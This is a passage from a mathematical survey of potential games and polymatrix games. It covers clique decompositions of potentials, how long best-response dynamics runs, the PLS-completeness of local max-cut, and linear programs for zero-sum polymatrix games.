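Instead of starting from pairwise payoffs, we can start from a potential and ask when the payoffs must be pairwise. Babichenko and Tamuz proved that if a graphical game, whose payoffs need not be pairwise, has an exact potential, then that potential is a sum of terms, one for each maximal clique of the graph. A clique is a set of players who are all neighbours of each other, and it is maximal if no other player can join it. Ortiz (2018), in a separate paper also called *Graphical Potential Games*, proved the same result and extended it to weighted potentials.

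Both proofs turn the potential $\Phi$ into a probability distribution in which profile $s$ has probability proportional to $e^{\Phi(s)}$, and apply the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, a classical result on random variables attached to the points of a graph. Arditti, Como and Fagnani (2020), in *Separable Games*, avoid probability and derive the Hammersley–Clifford theorem as a by-product. There is also a short direct argument.

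1. Choose a reference strategy for every player. For a set $U$ of players, let $\Phi(s_U)$ be the potential when the players in $U$ use their strategies in $s$ and everyone else uses the reference.
2. For each set $W$ of players, define $\varphi_W(s) = \sum_{U \subseteq W} (-1)^{|W| - |U|}\, \Phi(s_U)$. This is the part of the potential that arises only when all of $W$ act together. By inclusion and exclusion, adding up $\varphi_W(s)$ over all sets $W$ gives $\Phi(s)$.
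3. Suppose $W$ contains two players $i$ and $j$ who are not neighbours. Group the sum for $\varphi_W$ in fours, made up of a set $U$ without either player, $U$ with $i$, $U$ with $j$, and $U$ with both.
4. Up to sign, each group equals what $i$ gains by leaving the reference strategy when $j$ has left it, minus what $i$ gains when $j$ has not. Player $i$'s payoff does not depend on $j$, so the difference is zero, and $\varphi_W = 0$.

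Only cliques contribute, and we can absorb the term for a smaller clique into that of a maximal clique containing it.

If the graph has no triangles, no clique has more than two players. The potential is then a sum over edges (with a separate term for any player without neighbours), and each player's payoff is

$$u_i(s) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} P_{ij}(s_i, s_j) + f_i(s_{-i}),$$

where $f_i$ does not depend on $i$'s own strategy. So any exact potential game on a tree, a grid or a ring of four or more players is a polymatrix game of coordination edges, up to terms that players cannot influence. These terms need not be pairwise. Ana might get a bonus whenever Ben and Cleo both choose A, whatever she does.

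Ortiz remarks that the definition of a potential game on a tree gives no reason to expect this restriction. It rules out, for example, a game that Arditti and colleagues use to illustrate payoffs that are not pairwise. Each player decides whether to buy a tool at a cost $c$ between 0 and 1, and gets a benefit of 1 if they or any neighbour own one. A player's gain from buying is $1 - c$ if no neighbour has the tool and $-c$ if at least one does. Once one neighbour has bought the tool, a second neighbour's purchase makes no difference, so the gain is not a sum of separate effects from each neighbour.

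On a triangle this game has an exact potential, which is 1 if anybody buys, minus $c$ for each buyer. The first term depends on all three players and cannot be written as a sum over pairs. On a path of three players, where the two at the ends are not neighbours, the middle player's gain rules out an exact potential. Best-response dynamics still stops there, as it does on every graph. A player gains by buying exactly when no neighbour has bought, so every improving move raises the value of half the number of buyers, minus the number of edges where both players have bought. This ordinal potential is a sum over players and edges. Ortiz left open whether every graphical game with an ordinal potential has one that is a sum over cliques.

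Arditti and colleagues also found that influence in an exact potential game must be mutual. If Ben's choice affects Ana's incentives, then Ana's choice affects Ben's incentives. This rules out one-way links, such as those in the rings where each player only wants to match the player before them.

### Linear-quadratic network games

Influence also decides the matter when players choose amounts, such as hours of effort or units of output, instead of picking from a list. In a linear-quadratic network game, player $i$ chooses a number $x_i$ from an interval and receives

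$$u_i(x) = b_i x_i - \tfrac{1}{2} x_i^2 + \sum_{j \in N(i)} g_{ij}\, x_i x_j.$$

The first two terms depend only on $i$'s own choice, and we can include them in $i$'s payoff on any one of its edges, so this is a polymatrix game with a continuum of strategies. The number $g_{ij}$ again measures $j$'s influence on $i$. Player $i$'s best response is $b_i + \sum_j g_{ij} x_j$ when this value lies in the interval. Halving all payoffs in the earlier Cournot game with a price of $10 - Q$ gives a game of this form with $b_i = 4.5$ and both influences equal to −0.5.

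The cross-derivative of $u_i$ with respect to $x_i$ and $x_j$ is $g_{ij}$. By the test for continuous strategies, the game has an exact potential if and only if $g_{ij} = g_{ji}$ for every pair, and the potential is then

$$P(x) = \sum_i \left(b_i x_i - \tfrac{1}{2} x_i^2\right) + \sum_{\text{edges } ij} g_{ij}\, x_i x_j.$$

A game with unequal influences may still have a weighted potential. Suppose Ana influences Ben with strength 0.4 and he influences her with strength 0.1. Dividing Ben's payoffs by 4 makes the influences equal. Now suppose Cleo joins them, and she influences each of them as strongly as they influence her. The product of the influence ratios around the triangle is then 4 or 1/4, depending on the direction. It would have to be 1 for a weighted potential to exist, so no weights work.

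*Generalized potential games* (Duong, Dang-Ha and colleagues, 2019) restates the weighted cross-derivative test as whether rescaling the rows of the matrix of second derivatives can make it symmetric. The cycle condition answers this for a given matrix. In a linear-quadratic game the matrix is the same at every profile, so one check is enough. In general, checking each profile separately is not enough, because the same weights must work at every profile. For example, the two-firm Cournot game with a price of $21 - Q^2$ passes the check at every profile, since two firms form no cycle and their cross-derivatives always have the same sign, but it has no weighted potential.

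In *Best-response dynamics in directed network games* (Bayer, Kozics and Szőke, 2021), each player produces a good and also benefits or suffers from what others produce. The benefit is a concave function, so the payoffs need not be quadratic, but best responses are linear as above. Bayer and colleagues show that a change of units, such as counting one player's output in euros instead of dollars, can make all influences symmetric exactly when the two influences on each link have the same sign and the product of the influences around every cycle is the same in both directions. The networks that meet these conditions are also the only ones where the game has a quadratic best-response potential. In these networks, best-response dynamics converges to an equilibrium if there are finitely many equilibria and no player has to wait longer than some fixed number of steps for a turn.

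In one of their examples without this property, three players form a ring, and each produces 1 minus the output of the one before. If outputs start at (1, 0, 0) and player 3 moves first, then player 1, then player 2, play cycles through the same six profiles as in the matching triangle. It never gets closer to the only equilibrium, where each player produces 1/2. Even two players can loop when their effects on each other have opposite signs. For example, a host might produce 1 plus twice the parasite's output, while the parasite produces 1 minus half the host's. From (1, 0), the parasite moves to 0.5, the host to 2, the parasite back to 0 and the host back to 1.

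Best-response dynamics can also converge without symmetry. If we halve the influences in the ring, the same order of moves produces outputs of 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, which approach the equilibrium of 2/3. Bayer and colleagues proved that if the absolute values of the influences on each player add up to less than 1, there is a single equilibrium, and best-response dynamics converges to it from any starting point as long as every player keeps getting turns. These games also have a best-response potential, which is minus a weighted sum of the players' distances from their best responses. It is not quadratic unless the influences also meet the cycle condition.

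When influences are strong and only nearly symmetric, neither result applies. Rokade, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Network Games*, use a function whose change at each move matches the moving player's gain to within an error $\alpha$, which grows with the asymmetry of the influences. If players switch only when they gain more than $\alpha + \varepsilon$, each move raises the function by at least $\varepsilon$. The function is bounded, so play stops after finitely many moves, at an approximate equilibrium where nobody can gain more than $\alpha + \varepsilon$. In their example of four friends who influence each other strongly and almost equally, $\alpha$ is 0.33, about a tenth of the highest possible payoff of 3.30.

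## How many steps best-response dynamics takes

A potential guarantees that best-response dynamics stops, but play could first pass through an enormous number of profiles, with the potential rising only a tiny amount each time. The number of steps depends on how much the potential rises at each move.

### When every move gains enough

Suppose players switch only if they gain at least $e$. In an exact potential game, each switch then raises the potential by at least $e$, so the number of switches is at most

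$$\frac{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}{e}.$$

If players switch strategies only when they gain at least $e$, play stops at an approximate equilibrium, where no player can gain $e$ or more. In a polymatrix game with $m$ coordination edges whose common payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the potential lies between 0 and $m$. Each switch raises it by at least $e$, so there are at most $m/e$ switches. With 300 edges and $e = 0.01$, the bound is 30,000 switches, however many strategies the players have. Reducing $e$ to 0.001 raises the bound to 300,000.

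The same bound applies to ordinary best-response dynamics when every common payoff is a multiple of 0.01. Each move then raises the mover's payoff by at least 0.01, so play reaches an exact equilibrium within 30,000 moves. In a cut game, players earn the weights of their edges to the other side. If the weights are positive whole numbers, the number of moves is at most the total weight. *Local approximation of the Maximum Cut in regular graphs* (2019) notes that if every weight is 1, this limit is the number of edges.

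A similar argument covers a method for finding communities in networks. Felipe, Avrachenkov and Menasché (2025), in *From Leiden to Pleasure Island*, treat each node as a player who chooses a group, gaining $1 - \gamma$ for each neighbour in the group and losing $\gamma$ for each member who is not a neighbour. Two players in the same group get the same payoff from each other, so the game has an exact potential. The paper sets $\gamma$ to the share of all pairs of nodes that are linked. With 100 players and 500 links, $\gamma$ is 10/99, so each improving move raises the potential by at least 1/99. The potential has a range of at most 89,000/99, so there are at most 89,000 moves.

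The general bound on the number of steps is pseudo-polynomial, meaning it grows with the numerical size of the payoffs. Adding one decimal digit to every payoff can multiply the bound by ten, so best-response dynamics may take very many steps when payoffs have many digits.

Play is also short when there are only a few different weights, even if the weights have many digits. The potential of a cut game depends only on how many edges of each weight run between the two sides. With $m$ edges and $k$ different weights, the potential takes at most $(m+1)^k$ values, and each move reaches a new one. Two different weights on 300 edges therefore allow fewer than 90,601 moves. Ganian, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *A Parameterized-Complexity Framework for Finding Local Optima*, prove a stronger result for a family of problems that includes the cut game. They show that the time needed to find a local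 optimum is a fixed power of the size of the problem, multiplied by a factor that depends only on $k$.

### A game with one very long path

If there are many very unequal weights, play can take exponentially many steps. *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* (Michel and Scott, 2023) constructs cut games in which only one player can gain by moving at each profile along the way, so the order of moves makes no difference. The smallest game with the full pattern has 12 players. Players 1 to 8 form a chain, X and Y form a pair, and the other two are anchors that never move. The first anchor shares an edge with player 1.

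| Edge | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 56 |
| 2–3 and 3–4 | 40 each |
| 4–5 and 5–6 | 24 each |
| 6–7 and 7–8 | 8 each |
| X–Y | 7 |
| X–2, X–4, X–6 | 8, −8, 8 |
| Y–3, Y–5, Y–7 | 1, −1, 1 |
| First anchor–1 | 64 |
| First anchor–second anchor | 128 |

A negative weight is a loss for both players when they are on opposite sides. Neighbours in the chain start on opposite sides, as do X and Y, and so do the two anchors. Player 1, X and the first anchor start on the same side.

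1. Player 1 crosses to get away from the first anchor, gaining 64 − 56 = 8. Player 2 is now on the same side as player 1 and crosses too.
2. Player 2's move makes it worthwhile for X to cross, with a gain of 1. Y then crosses to get away from X.
3. Player 3 has edges of equal weight to players 2 and 4, so the small edge to Y decides. Only now that Y has moved does player 3 gain by crossing. Player 4 follows.
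4. Player 4's move sends X and then Y back across. That frees player 5, and player 6 follows.
5. Player 6's move makes X and Y cross a third time. That frees player 7, player 8 follows, and play stops.

This takes 14 moves, six of them by X and Y. The potential rises from 344 to 408. The three moves by X and the moves by players 3, 5 and 7 raise it by only 1 each.

To make the game longer, Michel and Scott replace the X–Y pair with a chain of eight players that has its own smaller pair. The first player of the new chain takes the role of X and the last takes the role of Y. The upper chain makes the lower chain run through its whole sequence three times, so a lower sequence of $T$ moves becomes one of $3T + 8$. A game with 20 chains has 164 players and 20,920,706,402 moves. Its largest weight has only 20 digits, so the game is short to write down. If the weights were scaled to make the largest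 1, some moves would gain less than $10^{-19}$, and players who ignored such small gains would stop much sooner.

### Finding an equilibrium by any method

The example shows that best-response dynamics can be slow. Another algorithm might still find a pure equilibrium quickly, because it does not have to move one player at a time or start from a given profile. David Johnson, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class PLS (polynomial local search) in 1988 to study that possibility.

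A problem in PLS asks for a solution that no neighbouring solution improves on, and it must have fast procedures for three tasks: producing some starting solution, computing the value of any solution, and finding a better neighbour or confirming that there is none. "Fast" means that the time grows at most as a fixed power of the input size. In a polymatrix game with coordination edges, a solution is a profile, its value is the potential, and its neighbours are the profiles that differ in one player's strategy. All three tasks are fast in this case, so finding a pure equilibrium belongs to PLS.

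A problem in PLS is PLS-complete if we can quickly translate every other problem in PLS into it and translate any solution back. A fast algorithm for one PLS-complete problem would therefore let us solve every problem in PLS quickly. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers believe none exists.

Alejandro Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that finding a pure equilibrium of the cut game is PLS-complete. The cut game is a polymatrix game with only coordination edges, so finding a pure equilibrium is at least as hard for that class of games. Cai and Daskalakis state that the problem is PLS-complete for the class too.

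Alex Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar proved the same for congestion games in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (2004). Congestion games are at least as hard as cut games with positive weights, because any such cut game can be turned into a congestion game. For each edge of weight $w$, create two resources, one for each side of the cut. A player uses their own side's resource for each of their edges. A resource costs nothing if one player uses it and $w$ each if two do. A player's cost is then the total weight of their edges to neighbours on their own side. This equals the total weight of all their edges, which is fixed, minus their payoff in the cut game, so the same moves are improvements in both games.

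Congestion games are easier when all players travel from the same origin to the same destination. Fabrikant and colleagues find the profile with the lowest Rosenthal potential in these games by solving a minimum-cost flow problem, for which fast algorithms exist.

PLS-completeness and long improvement paths are separate facts. A PLS-complete problem is hard for all algorithms if PLS contains any hard problems, while a result about path length covers only step-by-step improvement but needs no unproved assumption. Schäffer and Yannakakis connected the two with tight reductions, which also carry over the lengths of paths. If a problem is PLS-complete under tight reductions, as the cut game is, then it has instances with starting points from which every sequence of improving moves to a solution is exponentially long.

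Long sequences of improving moves do not imply that a problem is hard. Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy (2026), in *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP*, construct games on a path of $2n + 1$ players with five strategies each. Each edge is a coordination edge, and the player at one end of the path also has a bonus that depends on their own strategy. From a certain starting profile, there is only one improving move at every step. Each move raises the potential by exactly 1, and play takes $2^{n+3} - 7$ moves, which is 8,589,934,585 for 61 players.

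Yet a computer can find an equilibrium of this game almost instantly. It goes along the path and records, for each strategy of the current player, the highest potential the players up to that point can achieve. It computes 25 sums for each of the 60 edges, one for each pair of strategies, so 1,500 sums are enough to find the profile with the highest potential, which is a pure equilibrium.

### Players with few neighbours

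If each player in a cut game has at most two neighbours, best-response dynamics takes at most $n(n+1)/2$ moves for $n$ players, whatever the weights. A player with two neighbours decides whether to switch sides by comparing the weights of two edges, so only the order of the weights matters. We can therefore replace the smallest weight by 1, the next by 2 and so on, without changing which moves are improvements. There are at most $n$ edges, so the new weights add up to at most $n(n+1)/2$, and each move raises the total weight of the cut by at least 1. If some weights are negative, we rank all the weights by absolute value and keep their signs, and the same bound holds.

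Heimann and colleagues extend this argument to any coordination edges between players with two strategies and obtain a bound of $3n^2 + 4n$ moves. They credit the first quadratic bound to Artem Kaznatcheev, David Cohen and Peter Jeavons.

Ranking also works in congestion games where each player uses a single resource. A driver who switches roads compares one delay with another, so we can replace the delays by their ranks. With $n$ drivers and $r$ roads there are at most $nr$ different delays, and Rosenthal's potential has $n$ terms, so the drivers make fewer than $n^2 r$ moves. In Apt's example, with five drivers and three roads, they would make fewer than 75 moves, whatever the delays. Heiner Ackermann and colleagues proved in 2008 that best-response dynamics is also fast in matroid congestion games, a wider class in which strategies can contain several resources.

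When a player has three neighbours, the ranking of the edge weights may not determine the best response, because the player may have to compare one weight with the sum of the other two. Svatopluk Poljak nevertheless proved in 1995 that the number of moves in the cut game is then at most quadratic in the number of players. If the edges can have any common payoffs, however, three edge games per player are enough to force exponentially long play, as Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy (2026) show in *Closing All-Exp Gaps in Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem*.

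| Strategies per player | Edge games per player | Moves from the worst starting profile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | At most quadratic in the number of players |
| 2 (cut game) | 3 | At most quadratic |
| 2 (any common payoffs) | 3 | Can be exponential in every order of play |
| 2 (cut game) | 4 | Can be exponential in every order |
| 3 or 4 | 2 | Can be exponential in some orders; open whether in every order |
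| 5 | 2 | Can be exponential in every order |

The two rows with three edge games differ because common payoffs can include individual preferences and the cut game does not. A preference for one side acts like an extra edge to a player who never moves, so three edge games with preferences can have much the same effect as four edges in a cut game.

The complexity of finding a pure equilibrium of the cut game, by any algorithm, is known for every bound on the number of neighbours except four. Elsässer and Tscheuschner (2010), in *Settling the Complexity of Local Max-Cut (Almost) Completely*, proved that the problem is PLS-complete when players have at most five neighbours. With at most three, best-response dynamics finds an equilibrium quickly. With at most four, best-response dynamics can take exponentially long, but nobody knows whether the problem is PLS-complete.

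### Slightly random payoffs

Long paths need weights that fit together precisely, like those in Michel and Scott's game, where an edge of weight 1 determines the choice between two much heavier edges. In smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses the worst game they can, and its numbers are then changed slightly at random. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed this approach to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice despite its exponential worst case.

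In the usual model for the cut game, each weight is an independent random number between −1 and 1 whose probability density is at most $\phi$. If $\phi = 1/2$, every weight is uniform over the interval. If $\phi = 10$, an adversary who picks the densities can confine each weight to a range of width 0.1. As $\phi$ grows, the model approaches the worst case. The bounds below hold for the worst starting profile and the worst order of moves.

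The argument is short when players have few neighbours.

1. A player with $d$ neighbours gains a sum of $d$ weights by crossing, each with a plus or minus sign. There are $2^d$ ways to choose the signs.
2. For any one choice of signs, the probability that the sum lies between 0 and $\varepsilon$ is at most $\phi\varepsilon$.
3. If $n$ players have at most $d$ neighbours each, the probability that any player could ever make a gain that small is at most $n 2^d \phi \varepsilon$.
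4. Otherwise every move gains more than $\varepsilon$. The potential lies between $-m$ and $m$, so play takes at most $2m/\varepsilon$ moves.

For 100 players with four neighbours each and $\phi = 10$, setting $\varepsilon = 6.25 \times 10^{-7}$ makes the probability in step 3 at most 1%. Play therefore takes at most 640 million moves with at least 99% probability. This bound is loose, but it grows only polynomially in $n$, even if $d$ grows in proportion to $\log n$. Elsässer and Tscheuschner were the first to prove polynomial bounds for such graphs.

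When players have many neighbours, $2^d$ is too large. Proofs for those graphs add up the gains from two successive moves by the same player. The weight of an edge cancels if the neighbour has the same position at both moves, so only neighbours who moved an odd number of times in between affect the sum. Schwartzman (2024) uses this in *Local Max-Cut on Sparse Graphs* to prove a polynomial bound for graphs that are sparse everywhere, even if a few players have very many neighbours.

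On a complete graph, *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems* (2018), by Ali Bibak, Charles Carlson and Karthekeyan Chandrasekaran, gives a bound proportional to $\phi n^{7.83}$. For arbitrary graphs the best bound, which Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP*, proved, is

$$\phi\, n^{O(\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

This bound grows faster than any fixed power of $n$, but much more slowly than an exponential. Schwartzman calls finding a polynomial bound for all graphs a major open problem.

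Similar results hold for polymatrix games with only coordination edges, which this literature calls network coordination games. Boodaghians, Kulkarni and Mehta (2018), in *Smoothed Efficient Algorithms and Reductions for Network Coordination Games*, proved a polynomial bound for complete graphs and a quasi-polynomial bound, like that of Chen and colleagues, for general graphs. Both bounds assume a fixed number of strategies per player. Giannakopoulos, Grosz and Melissourgos (2022), in *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search*, proved polynomial bounds for games where each player has either a fixed number of neighbours and any number of strategies, or up to logarithmically many neighbours and a fixed number of strategies. They also proved a polynomial bound for congestion games in which each switch changes at most a fixed number of resources, a case that remains PLS-complete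 without noise.

Noise in the weights may not prevent long sequences if players can move together. Michel and Scott showed that if up to three players can cross together whenever this raises the potential, some sequences are exponentially long in $\sqrt{n}$, even with completely random weights. Some joint moves in their sequences raise the potential less than a single player crossing alone would have.

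### Players who make small mistakes

Suppose Ana and Ben each get 1 if both choose app A and nothing otherwise. If both are on B, neither gains by switching alone, so (B, B) is an equilibrium. But if there is any chance that Ben will choose A by mistake, Ana does better on A. Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium, from 1975, excludes equilibria like this one. It is a limit of equilibria in which players must choose every strategy with at least some small probability, as that probability goes to zero. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, also requires mistakes that lower a player's payoff more to be much less likely than mistakes that lower it less.

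Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, show that finding a pure perfect or pure proper equilibrium is PLS-complete in potential games with a compact description. Finding either one is therefore no harder, in this sense, than finding an arbitrary pure equilibrium. Their method runs best-response dynamics on payoffs written as polynomials in the probability $\varepsilon$ of a mistake. A player first compares payoffs without mistakes, then breaks ties by comparing the terms in $\varepsilon$, then those in $\varepsilon^2$, and so on. The potential rises under the same comparison, so play stops at a refined equilibrium.

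In three-player games where all players always receive equal payoffs, an algorithm can find a perfect equilibrium quickly, but deciding whether a given pure strategy profile is a perfect equilibrium is NP-hard.

Allowing for mistakes can also greatly lengthen or shorten play. For an example of shorter play, Anagnostides and colleagues start with a cut game with exponentially long paths and give every player the total payoff. They then add two players who each choose $d$ or $e$. If either chooses $d$, the cut game continues. If both choose $e$, every player receives a large reward, plus a bonus for each player on the left side.

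Suppose both additional players start on $d$. Neither gains by switching alone, so ordinary best responses follow the cut game's exponentially long path. But if each might choose $e$ by mistake, the other has a reason to choose $e$ too, because there is a small chance of the large reward. After each has had a turn, both are on $e$, and all the other players move to the left. Play then takes only polynomially many steps.

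In the reverse example, a trio of players replaces each player in the cut game. The trio chooses a side by majority vote, and its members get a small bonus if they are unanimous. No voter in a unanimous trio can change the trio's side alone, so ordinary play soon stops, whichever sides the trios are on. If the other two voters might make mistakes, each vote has a small chance of being decisive. Players then vote for the side that is better in the cut game, and play can follow the cut game's exponentially long path.

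Treating $\varepsilon$ as a symbol avoids having to decide how small it must be. If $\varepsilon$ is a number, its size can matter a great deal when players randomise. Anagnostides and colleagues construct a potential game with 21 players and two strategies each. With a minimum probability of only one in four billion for every strategy, the game still has an equilibrium that differs from every equilibrium of the original game by 1/2 in at least one player's probabilities. In polymatrix games with a potential, by contrast, there is always a sufficiently small $\varepsilon$ that can be written with only polynomially many digits.

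## Zero-sum polymatrix games

A polymatrix game has an exact potential when the two players on every edge influence each other equally. In a zero-sum polymatrix game, the players' payoffs sum to zero in every outcome. Some of these games, such as two-player matching pennies, have no pure equilibrium, so best-response dynamics never stop. A computer can still find a mixed equilibrium quickly, and when players learn from past play, their average strategies approach such an equilibrium.

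A game whose payoffs always sum to a nonzero constant works the same way, because subtracting the constant from one player's payoff does not change any player's incentives.

### Zero-sum as a property of the whole network

The simplest way to build a zero-sum polymatrix game is to put a constant-sum game on every edge. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2023) mentions fashion games, in which conformists want to dress like their neighbours and rebels want to dress differently. If every edge joins a conformist to a rebel, each edge is matching pennies, up to a constant.

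The total payoff can also be constant when the payoffs on individual edges do not have constant sums. In an example from Cai and colleagues, each evader chooses an exit, and each exit belongs to the territory of one inspector, who watches one exit there. An evader who leaves by an unwatched exit gets 1. If the exit is watched, its inspector gets 1 for that evader instead. The total payoff therefore equals the number of evaders, whatever the players choose.

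In one example, an evader faces two inspectors, the first responsible for exits A and B and the second for C and D. The evader's payoff comes from the edge with the inspector responsible for the exit they use. The payoffs on that edge add up to 1, and those on the other edge add up to 0. Neither edge has a constant sum, because its sum depends on which exit the evader uses, but the sum over both edges is always 1.

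### Rewriting the edges

Cai and colleagues proved that any zero-sum polymatrix game can be rewritten so that the two players' payoffs on each edge sum to a constant, without changing any player's total payoff. The proof moves parts of the payoffs from one edge to another.

Let $\sigma_{ij}(r,s)$ be the sum of the two payoffs on the edge between $i$ and $j$ when $i$ plays $r$ and $j$ plays $s$. Choose a reference strategy for each player and call it 1.

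1. Suppose player $i$ switches from 1 to $r$. The total of all payoffs in the game stays at zero, so the change in $\sigma_{ij}$ must cancel the changes on $i$'s other edges. Those do not depend on what $j$ is playing. Hence $\sigma_{ij}(r,s) - \sigma_{ij}(1,s)$ is the same for every $s$, and we can write it as $\delta_{ij}(r)$.
2. Whenever $i$ plays $r$, subtract $\delta_{ij}(r)$ from $i$'s payoff on this edge, and do the same for $j$ with $\delta_{ji}(s)$. The sum on the edge becomes $\sigma_{ij}(r,s) - \delta_{ij}(r) - \delta_{ji}(s) = \sigma_{ij}(1,1)$, which is constant.
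3. Over all of $i$'s edges, these subtractions add up to $\sum_j \delta_{ij}(r)$. That is the change in the total of all payoffs when $i$ switches from 1 to $r$, so it is zero, and $i$'s own total payoff is the same as before.

With A as the evader's reference, using C or D now adds 1 to the evader's payoff on the first inspector's edge and subtracts 1 from it on the second's. The payoffs on the first edge then always sum to 1, and those on the second always sum to 0. In effect, the evader starts with 1 and loses it to whichever inspector catches them.

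The same reasoning gives a fast test for whether a polymatrix game is zero-sum. Ten players with two strategies each have 1,024 possible outcomes, but the test needs only 56 equations: one for each of the 45 edges (step 1), one for each of the ten players (step 3), and one to confirm that the payoffs sum to zero in a single outcome.

The theorem also shows that zero-sum polymatrix games and exact potential games have little in common. When each player has two strategies and the payoffs on each edge sum to a constant, $g_{ij} = -g_{ji}$, where $g_{ij}$ is $j$'s influence on $i$. An exact potential requires $g_{ij} = g_{ji}$. A game satisfies both conditions only if every influence is zero, in which case no player's best choice depends on the other players.

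### Why preparing for the worst is not enough

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a two-player zero-sum game each player has a mixed strategy that guarantees at least their equilibrium payoff whatever the opponent does (the minmax theorem). Each player can therefore find an equilibrium strategy alone, by assuming that the opponent will minimise their payoff. This calculation is a linear program, the optimisation of a linear function under linear constraints, which fast algorithms can solve.

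Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *On a Network Generalization of the Minmax Theorem* (2009), note that the same method works for the player at the centre of a star, who can assume that each neighbour will try to minimise the centre's payoff. It fails on a triangle. Suppose Ana plays matching pennies for a stake of 2 with Ben and a stake of 1 with Cleo, and wants to match both. Cleo must also pay Ben 10 if he shows heads. Ben then shows heads regardless of Ana, so Ana shows heads too and wins 2 from him, while Cleo shows tails and wins 1 from Ana. This is an equilibrium in which Ana gets 1. The method would guarantee her only 0, because it assumes that Ben will try to beat her, when he gains more by showing heads to collect the 10 from Cleo.

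Daskalakis and Papadimitriou got around this by turning the network into a zero-sum game between two players who act as lawyers for the original players. Each lawyer picks one of the original players and a strategy for that player, and the lawyers receive what those two players would get from their edge game. A high-stakes side game, a generalized rock-paper-scissors with one move per original player, forces both lawyers to represent the original players almost equally often. An equilibrium of the lawyers' game gives an approximate equilibrium of the network, which can be rounded to an exact one. Lev Bregman and Ilya Fokin had already written these games as linear programs in the 1980s and 1990s, but their programs were exponentially large.

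### The linear program

Cai and Daskalakis extended the result to all zero-sum polymatrix games, and they credit Ozan Candogan with a much simpler program. Let $x$ be a profile of mixed strategies and $U_{ia}(x)$ the expected payoff of strategy $a$ to player $i$, as before. The program is

$$\min_{x,\,w} \ \sum_i w_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_i \ge U_{ia}(x) \ \text{ for every player } i \text{ and strategy } a.$$

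For a given $x$, the smallest allowed $w_i$ is the payoff of $i$'s best response, so the program minimizes the sum of the players' best-response payoffs over all profiles. Its optimal value is zero, and its solutions are exactly the equilibria.

1. Player $i$'s payoff $u_i(x)$ is an average of the numbers $U_{ia}(x)$, weighted by $i$'s own probabilities. The best of them is at least the average, so $w_i \ge u_i(x)$.
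2. Adding this up over the players gives $\sum_i w_i \ge \sum_i u_i(x) = 0$, because the payoffs add up to zero in every outcome and therefore also in expectation. The optimal value is at least zero.
3. By Nash's theorem there is an equilibrium $x^*$. There, nobody can do better than $u_i(x^*)$, so we can set $w_i = u_i(x^*)$, and the sum is zero. The optimal value is therefore exactly zero, and every equilibrium is a solution.
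4. Now take any solution $(x, w)$. The differences $w_i - u_i(x)$ add up to zero and none is negative, so each is zero. No strategy then pays player $i$ more than $u_i(x)$, and $x$ is an equilibrium.

Because the players' payoffs add up to zero at any profile, the sum of their best-response payoffs equals the total of what each player could gain by switching alone. If a computation stops early with this sum at 0.01, no player can gain more than 0.01, so the profile is an approximate equilibrium.

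Step 3 does not need Nash's theorem. Every linear program has a dual program with the same optimal value. The dual here maximises $\sum_j v_j$, where $v_j$ may not exceed the total that $j$'s neighbours would collect from $j$, whichever strategy $j$ uses. So $v_j$ is at most what they collect from $j$ under $j$'s actual mixed strategy. Summed over $j$, those amounts are all the payoffs in the game, which add up to zero. The dual's value is therefore at most zero. The original program's value is at least zero, and the two are equal, so both are zero. This proves that an equilibrium exists in these games using only linear programming, without Brouwer's theorem.

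### Where the proof needs pairwise payoffs

The argument in steps 1 to 4 holds for any zero-sum game with any number of players, because it does not use the assumption that payoffs are pairwise. The program does need that assumption to be linear, because pairwise payoffs make $U_{ia}(x)$ linear in the opponents' probabilities.

Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player with a single strategy who receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs. In the messaging game, this player would lose 4 if Ana and Ben both choose A, lose 2 if they both choose B, and get 0 otherwise. Ana and Ben's incentives do not change, so the game still has three separate equilibria, two pure and one mixed. No linear program for $x$ could have just these three points as its solutions, because any mixture of two solutions to a linear program is also a solution. The third player's payoff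 is not a sum over pairs. If it were, the effect of Ana's move from B to A would not depend on Ben's choice, but the payoff falls by 4 when Ben is on A and rises by 2 when he is on B.

A fast method for three-player zero-sum games would therefore solve every two-player game. Finding a mixed equilibrium of a two-player game is complete for PPAD, a class of problems whose solutions exist by a fixed-point argument, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem. Cai and Daskalakis conclude that pairwise payoffs are roughly the limit of tractability for multiplayer zero-sum games. The zero total matters even with pairwise payoffs, because finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete if the edge games are only strictly competitive, meaning zero-sum after rescaling.

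### Correlated play

Suppose a mediator draws a profile from a known probability distribution $z$ and tells each player what to play. Before the draw, each player decides whether to follow the instruction or to play one fixed strategy instead. If nobody expects to do better with a fixed strategy, $z$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium:

$$\sum_s z(s)\, u_i(s) \ \ge\ \sum_s z(s)\, u_i(a, s_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and strategy } a.$$

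In the messaging game, the mediator might toss one coin and send both Ana and Ben to A or both to B. Each then expects 1.5. A player who ignored the coin would expect 1 from always choosing A and 0.5 from always choosing B, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The marginals of the distribution are the probabilities with which each player uses each strategy, here one half for each. If Ana and Ben chose independently with these probabilities, A would be better than B for both, so the marginals are not an equilibrium.

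Cai and colleagues proved that the marginals $\hat{x}$ of any coarse correlated equilibrium of a zero-sum polymatrix game form a Nash equilibrium.

1. Let $w_i$ be player $i$'s expected payoff when everyone follows the mediator. These add up to zero, because the payoffs do in every profile the mediator might draw.
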